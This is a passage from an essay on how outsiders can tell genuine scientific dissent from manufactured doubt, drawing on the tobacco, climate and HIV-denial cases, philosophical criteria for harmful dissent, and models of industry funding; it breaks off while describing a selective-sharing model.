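# Telling genuine expert dissent from manufactured doubt in disputes over tobacco, climate and AI risk

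## The observer's problem in the tobacco and climate disputes

Governments, courts and newspapers often have to act on scientific warnings that they cannot check for themselves. When most of the relevant experts say a product is dangerous and a few deny it, the observer (a journalist, judge, legislator or citizen) must decide how much weight to give the few, without the training to judge the evidence. Dissent is disagreement with a scientific claim that most relevant experts accept, and a dissenter may be right or wrong, sincere or not. Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party deliberately creates or amplifies to delay action on a risk.

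Genuine expert dissent and manufactured doubt can be hard for an outsider to tell apart. A scientist who honestly finds the evidence weak may use the same words, in the same newspaper, as one recruited by a company to call it weak. The cigarette and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns of manufactured doubt are the best documented because leaks and lawsuits eventually made many of their files public. People now cite both as precedents when AI experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

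### How the cigarette companies organised doubt

In December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies linking smoking to lung cancer had frightened them, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. It dates the meeting to 15 December, while Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* gives the 14th. The executives brought in the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose memo of 24 December described "a serious problem of public relations". The firm's head, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the aim was to amplify sceptics of the link between smoking and disease, partly by funding research.

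The public learned of the new policy on 4 January 1954, from a full-page advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million Americans, according to Cummings and Pollay in *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*. *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, an archive copy of the text, lists fourteen companies and trade associations as sponsors. In the advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (1954) introduced itself and pledged that the companies would pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", set up the committee to do it, and put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge, with an advisory board of scientists who had no stake in cigarettes.

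An honest industry might have made much the same promise. But according to Tobacco Tactics, Hill & Knowlton ran the committee, and PBS says its task was to keep repeating that nobody had proved smoking harmful. The committee was renamed the Council for Tobacco Research and lasted until the companies' 1998 settlement with the American states, which required its dissolution. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* adds that a federal court later banned the companies from rebuilding it in another form.

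The tobacco dispute was harder for an observer to judge in 1954 than it looks in hindsight. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), the judgment in the American government's fraud case against the companies, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the evidence against smoking grew from 1953 but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. So for its first ten years the committee was exploiting an open question rather than dissenting from a consensus. Kessler also found that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence, but no newspaper reader could have known that.

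After 1964 the companies were arguing against settled science. The most quoted sentence on the subject dates from 1969, when somebody at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product", reasoning that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts about smoking already in the public's mind. The line comes from a nine-page proposal for advertisements, though it is often quoted as if it came from a plan for corrupting research. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* suggests that the writer was a brand marketing supervisor, and reports that the company later tested advertisements for its KOOL cigarettes with text about smoking and disease printed alongside. The proposal is good evidence that the company wanted a public controversy, but much weaker evidence of how the industry dealt with scientists.

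### How the methods travelled

The American sugar industry set up a foundation in 1943 to pay for research that supported its position. In 1954 the cigarette makers' research committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* treats the appointment as a way the tobacco industry could have learned sugar's techniques. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* goes further and credits sugar with inventing many of the methods. Hockett's appointment shows that he brought experience from sugar's campaign to tobacco's, but it doesn't establish which industry invented the methods.

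The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made a similar case about tobacco and climate in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), whose subtitle refers to "a handful of scientists". Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, advised the cigarette company R.J. Reynolds on its medical research programme from 1979. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that by the end of the decade was disputing the case for man-made warming. Another physicist, Fred Singer, attacked both official findings on second-hand smoke and the consensus on climate. The overlap of a few people does not by itself show that everyone who doubted climate science belonged to a campaign.

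The methods spread much more widely than the people did. Project Syndicate describes a trade in "product defense", in which makers of lead, benzene, beryllium and other hazardous substances hire experts to find flaws in every unwelcome study. These experts often call the evidence inconclusive and ask for more research rather than deny that the substance causes the disease. While the argument stays on the science, nobody debates regulation. On climate, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised clients in a 2002 strategy memo that voters saw no scientific consensus on global warming and would change their views if they came to believe the science was settled.

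Luntz's advice and the 1969 proposal both targeted the public's view of what scientists believed. Such a campaign does not need to change any researcher's mind. The philosopher David Harker (2015) calls the result a "created" controversy, in which experts broadly agree but the public sees deep uncertainty.

### When the internal documents came out

Hill gave his papers to a Wisconsin archive shortly after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, and the archive kept them sealed until 1989. Cummings and Pollay wonder whether he had moral qualms and wanted the papers to become public. The next release began by chance in 1988, when a law firm working for Brown & Williamson hired a paralegal, Merrell Williams, to review company papers for anything that could hurt the company in court. He kept copies of thousands of pages, and on 12 May 1994 a box of them reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the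 University of California, San Francisco, with "Mr Butts" as the return address. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, Brown & Williamson went to court to keep the papers from the public and lost. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the first studies of them, introduced by *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995).

Lawsuits then brought out documents that leaks had not. Four states sued the companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco's Files Opened for Trial Use* reported that in April 1998 the US Supreme Court cleared the way for the release of 39,000 confidential documents. Minnesota's settlement the same year released roughly 33 million pages. *Tobacco documents* (Glantz, 2021) reports that by September 2021, when court-ordered disclosure ended, the San Francisco archive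 held 92.6 million pages and had been used in 1,033 papers, news stories, reports and books.

In the climate dispute, the delay before internal documents became public varied more, from weeks to decades. In April 1998 the *New York Times* obtained a plan, drafted that month at the American Petroleum Institute, to make the public more aware of uncertainties in climate science. Luntz's memo surfaced in 2003, about a year after he wrote it. But Exxon's own climate research from the late 1970s and 1980s did not become widely known until *InsideClimate News* published it in 2015.

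Hill's papers did not open until 35 years after the Frank Statement was published. For most of a dispute, then, the people who have to judge it cannot use internal documents. Once the files are open, researchers can use them to check which of the signs visible in 1954 or 1990 correctly distinguished genuine dissent from manufactured doubt.

### Goldman's novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what an outsider can do without such a key. His novice listens to two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in their field, or none firm enough to use, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman compares the novice with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out which witness was really there and which has good eyesight. Does anything similar work for scientists?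 He lists five possible sources of evidence:

- **The arguments the experts give.** The novice usually cannot check the premises, but may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other never manages a reply. Goldman thinks this a fair but delicate sign, because lawyers can coach a witness to sound fluent.
- **Agreement from other experts.** Numbers help, provided that the experts who agree did not simply copy one another.
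- **Appraisals by "meta-experts"**, people qualified to rate the two experts. Degrees and professional accreditation belong here.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.
- **Track record.** Goldman suggests that this may be the best of the five. Only an astronomer can say today whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will be able to check.

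The Frank Statement looks well designed when compared with this list. Its sponsors could not offer the novice a track record, so they offered a director with a national reputation, a board with no stake in cigarettes and "distinguished men from medicine, science, and education". They were advertising what a sensible outsider looks for in an expert. This is a general problem for Goldman's approach, because anyone who knows what novices look for can try to supply it. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It grants that novices have little hope of settling the scientific question themselves, but doubts that rating the experts will reliably give them a better-justified answer.

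### The two errors

An observer can go wrong by trusting a paid dissenter or by dismissing a dissenter who is right. Trusting a paid dissenter delays action. Smokers who believed that the harm from smoking was still in question had a reason to keep smoking, and legislators who believed it had a reason to wait.

When a dissenter who is right is dismissed, a mistaken majority goes uncorrected. John Snow, the London doctor who traced the cholera outbreak of 1854 to a single water pump, disagreed with most medical authorities of his day, who blamed bad air. More than 500 people died in ten days. Snow used a map of the victims' homes to argue for taking the handle off the pump, and Project Syndicate credits the decision with saving hundreds of lives. That is probably too generous, since Snow himself conceded that the outbreak was already fading as residents fled. Still, if London had ignored him,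 its people would have gone on drinking sewage. Other dissenters deny a danger, as the cigarette companies' scientists did. If such a dissenter is right but is dismissed, the public pays for precautions against a harm that does not exist, and a producer loses a harmless product.

Caution alone does not prevent both errors. Observers determined not to be fooled by company scientists again after tobacco will ignore more of the honest ones, but if they listen to everyone, they will also listen to the next industry committee set up to manufacture doubt. Better evidence for telling genuine dissent from manufactured doubt can reduce both errors.

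### What a marker is worth

A marker is an observable feature of a dissenter or a campaign that is more common in one kind of dissent than in the other. Its value as evidence depends on how much more common. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a certain marker appears in 80% of manufactured cases and in 20% of genuine ones, and that the observer begins with even odds. Seeing the marker multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

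odds after = odds before × (80% ÷ 20%) = 1 × 4, or 4 to 1 that the doubt is manufactured.

A second, independent marker of the same strength multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1 that the doubt is manufactured. Such a marker is missing from 20% of manufactured cases and 80% of genuine ones, so its absence turns even odds into 4 to 1 that the dissent is genuine.

The starting odds matter as much as the markers. If only one case of dissent in ten is manufactured, the observer starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a given case is manufactured. One marker raises the odds to 4 to 9, so the dissenter is still more likely to be genuine. Both markers together raise them to 16 to 9, which makes manufactured dissent more likely.

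In real cases, the markers are often not independent. A company that pays a scientist may also book the scientist's television interviews, so an observer who treats the payment and the interviews as separate evidence is partly counting the same thing twice. If, among cases that already show the first marker, the second appears in 90% of the manufactured ones and 60% of the genuine ones, it multiplies the odds of manufactured doubt by only 1.5, from 4:1 to 6:1. If the two markers always appear together, the second adds nothing and the odds stay at 4:1.

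Goldman uses the same arithmetic on the head-count of experts. Let expert X believe a hypothesis, and let Y agree. What Y adds is this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

A disciple who always follows X agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who follows X only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds weight only if Y is more likely to disagree when X is wrong than when X is right. So a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group who take their views from one another, and this can favour dissenters as easily as the majority. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects the general principle that opinions which depend on each other add nothing, and argues that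 Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle can fail because people choose whom to follow, and if a disciple is good at choosing teachers, that choice gives a novice some evidence about the teacher.

An observer deciding when to stop listening to a dissenter has to compare the harm of ignoring an honest one with the harm of heeding a paid one. If the first harm is on average ten times the second, the odds that the dissenter is paid must exceed 10 to 1, so 4 to 1 is not enough and 16 to 1 is. These odds concern only where the doubt came from, not whether it is correct, since a scientist on a company's payroll can be right about the chemistry and a sincere, unpaid one can be wrong.

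## What makes dissent harmful or manufactured

Harmful dissent and manufactured doubt are different things, although the tobacco campaign was both. Doubt counts as manufactured because of its origin, whereas most philosophers who write about bad dissent define it by its effects on science and the public. A scientist who makes an honest mistake in public can do great harm without manufacturing doubt, and a company can pay for doubts that never persuade anyone.

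In *Controversy Over Uncertainty*, the rhetoric scholar Ceccarelli (2010) calls a controversy manufactured when specialists hardly disagree and somebody invents a dispute for the public to reach a political goal. The goal is often delay, but opponents of evolution invent a scientific debate to win a new policy, which is that schools teach the debate. Researchers usually prove manufacture from leaked planning documents, and less often by showing that a speaker treats uncertainty as decisive in one case and unimportant in another. Leaks can take decades, as they did with tobacco, but anyone who has a speaker's old speeches can check them for inconsistency.

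### Why bad motives are not enough

*Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) uses a case from around 2007 to test common intuitions about what makes dissent bad. By its account, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

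Scientists who work within an established theory usually know what answer they expect, and when an experiment fails to give it, they suspect the experiment first. So wanting one particular answer may not explain where the institute went wrong. Its political and economic motive may not either, because researchers who want money or fame as well as the truth can serve science better than those who want only the truth. The hope of being first spreads them over more lines of research.

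Biddle and Leuschner find it plausible that dissent is harmful when it comes from somebody who cares only about money, but they reject this as a working test. The test misses people who sincerely believe that humans are not warming the planet. It also requires an outsider to establish that a scientist has no interest in the truth, which is extremely hard to do.

### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

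Their own definition starts from inductive risk, the harm that follows from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. No experiment makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, the claim that a drug has no serious side effects needs stronger support than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

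Research on bisphenol A, an industrial chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, shows how a choice of method can shift the risk of error from one group to another. Biddle and Leuschner report that 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. This made a false alarm less likely, which protected the manufacturers, but it made a missed danger much more likely. It also broke a convention of toxicology, spelled out by an expert group convened by the US National Toxicology Program, that researchers should use animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested. Biddle and Leuschner consider these studies biased because they broke that convention. Without the convention, the industry could say that it had only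 struck a different balance between the two errors.

They conclude that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to the growth of knowledge if all of these are true:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The dissenting research avoids producer risk (the harm an error does to the makers of a product) at the expense of public risk (the harm it does to everyone else).
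4. Producer risk and public risk fall largely on different people.

Miller (2021), in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, applies the list to smoking, where industry-funded dissent lasted from the mid-1950s to the mid-2000s. Smokers and people near them fell ill and died. The research relied on dubious standards and favored the companies' profits over health, and the public bore most of the harm.

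An outsider in 1954 could already see that a mistake about smoking could be deadly and that smokers would suffer for it more than the companies. But both facts were equally true when the doubts came from an honest statistician who found the early evidence thin. To tell that statistician from a hired one, the outsider had to judge whether the research broke the standards of its field and leaned towards the companies, which takes training that outsiders lack.

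The four conditions do not mention damage to knowledge. Biddle and Leuschner make that link by arguing that, as society now works, think tanks and newspapers carry poor studies to politicians when an industry has money at stake, and scientists have to keep answering them. Their main example is the "hockey stick", a graph of past temperatures that the climate scientist Michael Mann and two colleagues published in 1998 and extended in 1999. Two critics from outside climate science, Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, attacked it in 2003 and 2005. By Biddle and Leuschner's account, the critics first used the wrong version of the data and then discarded a real warming pattern as noise. In June 2005 a congressman, Joe Barton, demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history, and Mann had to hire lawyers. Bad work against Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative is still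 bad science, but physicists who defend the claim face nothing like this because no industry has a reason to promote such work.

Biddle and Leuschner also suspect that such attacks make other researchers timid. Some climate scientists told Oreskes and Conway that they avoided strong claims for fear of attack. How far this has changed published findings is still uncertain.

### Duesberg, Mbeki and HIV

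Peter Duesberg had the credentials that Goldman's novice would look for. He was a professor of molecular biology at the University of California, Berkeley, had helped identify the first known cancer gene in a virus, and belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1987 he began to argue in print that HIV does not cause AIDS. Other specialists considered the argument and rejected it, but Duesberg did not give it up.

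In October 1998 the South African government refused to supply pregnant women with AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. A year later Thabo Mbeki, by then president, and other leaders began defending the refusal by saying that scientists disagreed about the drug's safety. In 2000 Mbeki convened an advisory panel made up half of mainstream scientists and half of people who denied that HIV causes AIDS, including Duesberg. Kowalenko writes in *Thabo Mbeki, Postmodernism, and the Consequences* that the deniers with real expertise in the disease probably never numbered more than a few dozen. In 2000 more than 5,000 scientists signed the Durban Declaration, which called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive, and unambiguous".

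Mbeki presented the matter as one of free speech. In a letter to world leaders in April 2000, he pointed out that these scientists included Nobel laureates and members of academies, and compared the shunning of them to apartheid's silencing of its opponents. Jones (2002) quotes the letter at length in *Dissident Versus Loyalist*. Mbeki went further in documents that circulated anonymously or under an ally's name, claiming that drug companies promoted the HIV theory to sell medicines and that the theory rested on racist ideas about African sexuality. His suspicion had some historical basis, because white South African governments had used medical claims to justify oppression. He cited the removal of black Africans from Cape Town's District Six in 1901 on the pretext that they spread plague.

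The government restricted the use of nevirapine, another antiretroviral, even when the maker donated it, and obstructed grants from an international fund that would have paid for treatment. Nattrass (2006), in *AIDS and the Scientific Governance of Medicine in South Africa*, describes a shift from questioning the science to resisting the treatment programmes. South Africans with HIV could not get free antiretrovirals from the state until 2004, many years after people in poorer Namibia could. Kowalenko cites an estimate by Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) that the policy caused 330,000 to 343,000 preventable adult deaths from 2000 to 2005.

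Ceccarelli thinks that Mbeki manufactured this doubt to justify spending less. Before becoming president, Mbeki had argued forcefully that patients should have even unproven drugs, because it was unethical to wait for certainty. That inconsistency was public at the time, but it is weaker evidence than a leaked memo, since a politician who distrusted Western drug companies might sincerely hold their products to a harsher standard. In a review of *The Fight against Doubt*, Furman attributes the policy to mistrust, because Mbeki suspected mainstream scientists of at least implicit racism and looked for other scientists. Miller attributes Duesberg's persistence to personal investment in his own theory and to the political support that he and his allies found. On that account, the doubt began as sincere dissent and became deadly when a head of state acted on it.

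Mbeki wanted the two sides to sit around a table and produce their evidence. Jones argues that a policymaker without scientific training should not try to settle a dispute this way, because he cannot judge the evidence. The policymaker should instead ask whose belief is less likely to be biased, where an unbiased belief is one that rests on evidence and gives way to counter-evidence. Before a whole field accepts a claim, somebody has to defend it in print with evidence, and everyone else in the field can attack it. One scientist's private conviction has not been tested this way. Jones grants that dissidents are good for science and that any one of them may be right. His reasoning holds only if critics can publish and their colleagues will read them. In this case, an observer could see by the middle of 2000, before most of the deaths, which side had persuaded the field.

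### Producers on both sides

De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2018), in *The Fight Against Doubt*, argue that all the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. They challenge Biddle and Leuschner's definition with two clear cases of harmful dissent, HIV denial and the claim that childhood vaccines are unsafe. Both run against the financial interests of drug companies, so neither sacrifices the public to protect a producer. Even the climate case is less clear than it looks, since makers of alternative energy gain from the mainstream view. Miller points out that these examples do not strictly refute the definition, because its four conditions together are meant only to be enough to make dissent harmful, and dissent could be harmful without meeting them. But a definition that misses such clear cases is not much use to an observer.

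*AIDS Denialism vs Science* reports that vitamin salesmen, notably the Dr. Rath Health Foundation, used HIV denial to promote their products. The large drug companies were not behind it, so an observer who looks only for the best-known industry in a dispute can miss the one that profits from the doubt.

Oddly, the condition about producers also can apply to dissenters who deny a danger but not to those who raise a false alarm, because a false alarm errs in the public's favour and against the producer. Experts who warn of catastrophe from AI could therefore never meet the condition, however poor their work.

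### Three repairs

Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), in *On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent*, argue that two factors produce harm in a wide range of circumstances: somebody produces skewed science, and somebody spreads it effectively to the public. They drop stakes and interests from the core of the definition because these contribute to harm only in the right circumstances. A political agenda or a severe risk makes both core factors more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Amadi (2017), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, adds that interests and values are present throughout policy-relevant research, so finding them in a dissenter's work does not distinguish it from other work in the field.

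This version fits the South African case well. Duesberg's theory did limited damage in the journals but enormous damage once a president promoted it. An outsider can also observe publicity directly. But a correct dissenter may get just as much publicity, so the outsider still needs to know whether the science is skewed, which is a question for specialists.

Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, keeps Biddle and Leuschner's four criteria but no longer requires all of them. Instead, the observer judges how far the dissent meets each one and weighs them together. HIV denial can then score low on protecting producers and still count as harmful because so many lives were at stake and the dissenters' science was so poor. The verdict can also change over time. Saying "Nobody has proved that smoking causes cancer" was much less objectionable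 in 1954 than in 1970, and a sliding scale can reflect that difference. But two observers who weight the criteria differently may disagree about the same dissenter, with no obvious way to settle it.

Miller replaces the list with three requirements, and dissent that fails any one of them is inappropriate:

- A politically legitimate process must have produced the dissenting view and, if a government acts on it, led to its adoption. Massive lobbying could break this rule.
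- If the dissenters turn out to be wrong, the resulting harms and benefits must fall fairly across society.
- The dissenters must use standards of evidence that allow meaningful findings and that do not knowingly rule out an unwelcome result.

The rule about evidence leaves room for judgement. By convention, many fields accept a result if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time. Miller would allow 7% where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, but not 45%, which would let in results barely distinguishable from chance. His example of a rigged standard involves corn that engineers had modified to poison rootworms. In a 2001 experiment, almost all the ladybugs that ate the corn had died after eight days. In a later experiment, a researcher employed by the industry stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs. Readers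 who know no biology can see the flaw if both experiments are published.

Fairness is harder to apply. It may seem irrelevant, since a claim can be true even if acting on it would hurt the wrong people. Miller replies that scientists make value judgements throughout their research, so bad judgements undermine the resulting claims. This argument is more persuasive for the choice of a rat strain than for a theory as a whole.

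The HIV dispute raises a further problem because the two sides disagreed about the danger itself. The deniers held that the treatments caused the symptoms of AIDS, so each side could accuse the other of exposing patients to an unfair risk. Miller's solution is to use the risk estimate of whichever side is more likely to have knowledge. A consensus probably rests on knowledge if the people who share it mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions, have evidence that appears to come from a variety of methods, and are socially diverse (men and women, public and private employees, liberals and conservatives).

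Diversity is the easiest of these for an outsider to check. It also bears on Goldman's worry about experts who copy one another, since people with different employers and politics are less likely to share one bias. Miller judges that the consensus on HIV passes his test and that personal investment best explains the dissent, though he says he lacked space to include his evidence for this. He also applies the test to Copernicus. The Church blocked rival views of the heavens, so the consensus did not rest on knowledge. But Copernicus could not explain why the stars showed no shift in position as the Earth moved, so Miller considers his theory a correct guess rather than knowledge. The test therefore favours neither side, which seems right, but it would not have helped anyone who had to choose between them.

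### Can any test work?

Finding out whether specialists really disagree is easier than picking the right expert. Martini and Andreoletti (2021), in *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies*, propose six criteria that rely mostly on the social structure of science, and apply them to statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The titles of two papers they cite show why an outsider might want help. The title of a 2017 paper calls statin denial "an internet-driven cult with deadly consequences". The title of a 2016 paper, about giving statins to people who do not yet have heart disease, says "the debate is intense, but the data are weak". Both can be fair because they concern different claims, so an observer who asks whether "the statin controversy" is genuine first needs to say which claim is in dispute.

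De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that criteria will ever separate good dissent from bad, since each one lets in some bad dissent or shuts out some good. A ban on financial interests would exclude Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety who, according to Furman, has investments in the vaccine industry. A rule against breaking scientific standards fails when both sides accept the standard and accuse each other of breaking it. Everyone in the hockey-stick dispute, for example, agreed that scientists should discard noise and keep the signal, but they disagreed about which was which. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014), Intemann and de Melo-Martín had already rejected the idea that acceptable dissenters are those who respond to criticism and share some standards with their opponents.

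*Who's Afraid of Dissent?* (2014) calls it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to policy, and recommends working on trust instead. Had Mbeki trusted mainstream scientists, the argument goes, Duesberg's views would not have mattered. Nash (2018), in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that some dissent deserves a direct response, and that the context should decide which. Trust also takes years to build, so working on it would not have helped a health official in 2000 who had to decide that month whether to buy AZT.

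Elliott (2024), in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, accepts that criteria like Miller's can identify flagrant cases and asks what to do about less clear ones, such as the dispute over bisphenol A. Some commentators attribute doubts about the chemical's dangers to the chemical industry's influence, while others think the doubters have reasonable arguments. The two groups would disagree about whether Miller's rules had been broken.

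Elliott's main example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne bacterial infection. Doctors normally treat it with antibiotics for 10 to 28 days, and the mainstream view is that few patients have symptoms afterwards. Dissenting doctors and patients think that perhaps 10–20% do, and that months of antibiotics sometimes help. Randomised trials count against them, and most specialists read those trials as showing no benefit. Long courses can also have serious side effects. Prominent experts have called the dissenting view "antiscientific, baseless and unethical".

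The dissenters have specific replies. Some trials found that fatigue improved for a time. In at least some trials, many patients had already taken a lot of antibiotics, which might have made them less likely to benefit. Each trial also tested a single drug, whereas the dissenting doctors often combine several. Critics also say the trials were too small to detect a modest effect. Elliott treats the dispute as partly about values, namely how much a case report should count against a trial and how much risk a desperate patient may accept for a speculative benefit. A doctor could think the dissenters are probably wrong and still tell such a patient about their view, along with the fact that most experts advise against the treatment.

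This is sensible advice for a clinic, but it does little to identify manufactured doubt. Elliott finds value judgements in nearly every dispute, including those over evolution and vaccines, so their presence cannot show which dissenters deserve a hearing. Furman adds in her review that an outsider often needs technical training just to notice a value judgement, such as how much weight each type of household gets in a measure of consumer prices.

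### Independent and right are different questions

Much of the trouble with these definitions comes from asking one test to answer two questions. One is whether a dissenter is independent, meaning that the view does not depend on an interested party's money or direction. The other is whether the dissenter is right. Every combination occurs:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers | Duesberg, on HIV |
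| **Not independent** | The diet-food industry, which denied in 1977 that saccharin's tumours in rats meant a cancer risk for people | The cigarette companies' scientists, on lung cancer |

Funding and good faith are mainly evidence about whether a dissenter is independent. They bear on whether the dissenter is right only to the extent that independent dissenters are right more often than hired ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that independent dissenters from a settled consensus are right 5% of the time and hired ones 1%. An independent dissenter is then five times as likely to be right as a hired one, but the odds still favour the majority by 19 to 1. Mbeki could have been correct that nobody had paid Duesberg to dissent and still have had no good reason to withhold the drugs.

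## Funding as a marker

Judging whether a dissenter is independent usually starts with asking who pays them, but how much the answer reveals depends on what the money is for. A company can bias how researchers design and report their studies. It can also pay researchers whose honest methods already suit it (selective funding), or publicise only the honest results that help it, whoever paid for them (selective sharing). The funding statement at the end of a paper may lead a reader to suspect biased design. It is less useful for detecting selective funding, and it cannot reveal selective sharing, because the scientists may never have taken money from the company.

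Even biased design is hard to see in a single study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies involving Meta, the owner of Facebook. In a study of benefits to users' well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results that chance alone would produce less than 10% of the time. A later collaboration with academics, on possible harms to the 2020 American election, used a stricter rule that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers treated the result as not significant, though it would have counted under the looser rule. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and neither study looks wrong on its own.

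### Selective funding

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates selective funding with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown thought that suppressing irregular beats might prevent heart attacks, but warned that the drugs could make the problem worse. His colleagues judged a drug by whether patients died. Morganroth and Winkle, who were more enthusiastic about the drugs, judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which they could find out in days or weeks instead of years.

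Drug companies paid for the quicker studies. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published many papers and chaired a conference the manufacturers held on how the American drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using the quicker measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs raised the risk of death, and they may have killed tens of thousands of people or more.

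Morganroth had favoured the same methods before the companies hired him, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner built a computer model to check whether funding could mislead a field in which nobody changes a view for money. It works like this:

1. Twenty scientists compare treatment A, which succeeds 50% of the time, with treatment B, which succeeds 45% of the time. In the heart example, A is giving no drug.
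2. Each scientist's method has a random bias of its own, so B looks better than it is to some of them and worse to others.
3. In each round the scientists run trials of whichever treatment they think better, share the results and revise their beliefs.
4. Occasionally a scientist leaves. The replacement copies the method of a remaining scientist, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.
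5. A company pays for extra trials by scientists whose methods flatter B by more than a set margin.

Suppose, for illustration, that all twenty run 75 trials per round and the company pays five of them to run 100 more. The favoured five now train about 44% of newcomers instead of 25%:

(5 × 175) ÷ (5 × 175 + 15 × 75) = 875 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 44%

The newcomers then produce more results that favour B, which sway everyone else. In the simulations, company money made the community less likely to settle on A, and larger sums lowered the likelihood further. The money had no such effect if all the scientists used equally biased methods, because the company then gained nothing by choosing whom to fund.

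Public grants could make matters worse. A public agency that funded the most productive scientists mostly rewarded people whom the company had made productive. It did better if it ignored company-funded trials when assessing applicants. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, doubt that an agency could reliably identify those trials. They also object that no company knows in advance how often each scientist's method will favour its product. In their version, the company has to learn this from results, and it still pulls the field away from the truth. An agency that awarded grants at random counteracted the effect.

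A company can benefit from choosing which research to support even when the research is sound. The tobacco industry's research committee supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work let the companies point to a cause of the disease other than smoking.

Drug companies' payments to Morganroth in 1985 were weak evidence about his honesty. They were a better reason to discount the number of cardiologists who agreed with him, because company money had helped produce that agreement. Selective funding would tend to concentrate company ties among a few researchers, and social media research shows this pattern. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that a tenth of the 1,210 authors it examined accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. The companies may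 have picked these people for their views, or because they were the best-known researchers.

### Selective sharing

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, model a propagandist who pays no scientists. A community of scientists is testing whether a new action, B, works better than a familiar one, A, which succeeds half the time. In the tobacco case, B would be giving up cigarettes. B is better, and the scientists usually find this out. Policymakers do no experiments. They start out doubtful about B, and each listens to some of the scientists. After each round of experiments, the propagandist reads every result and sends the policymakers only the studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded. These studies are all real and honestly done.

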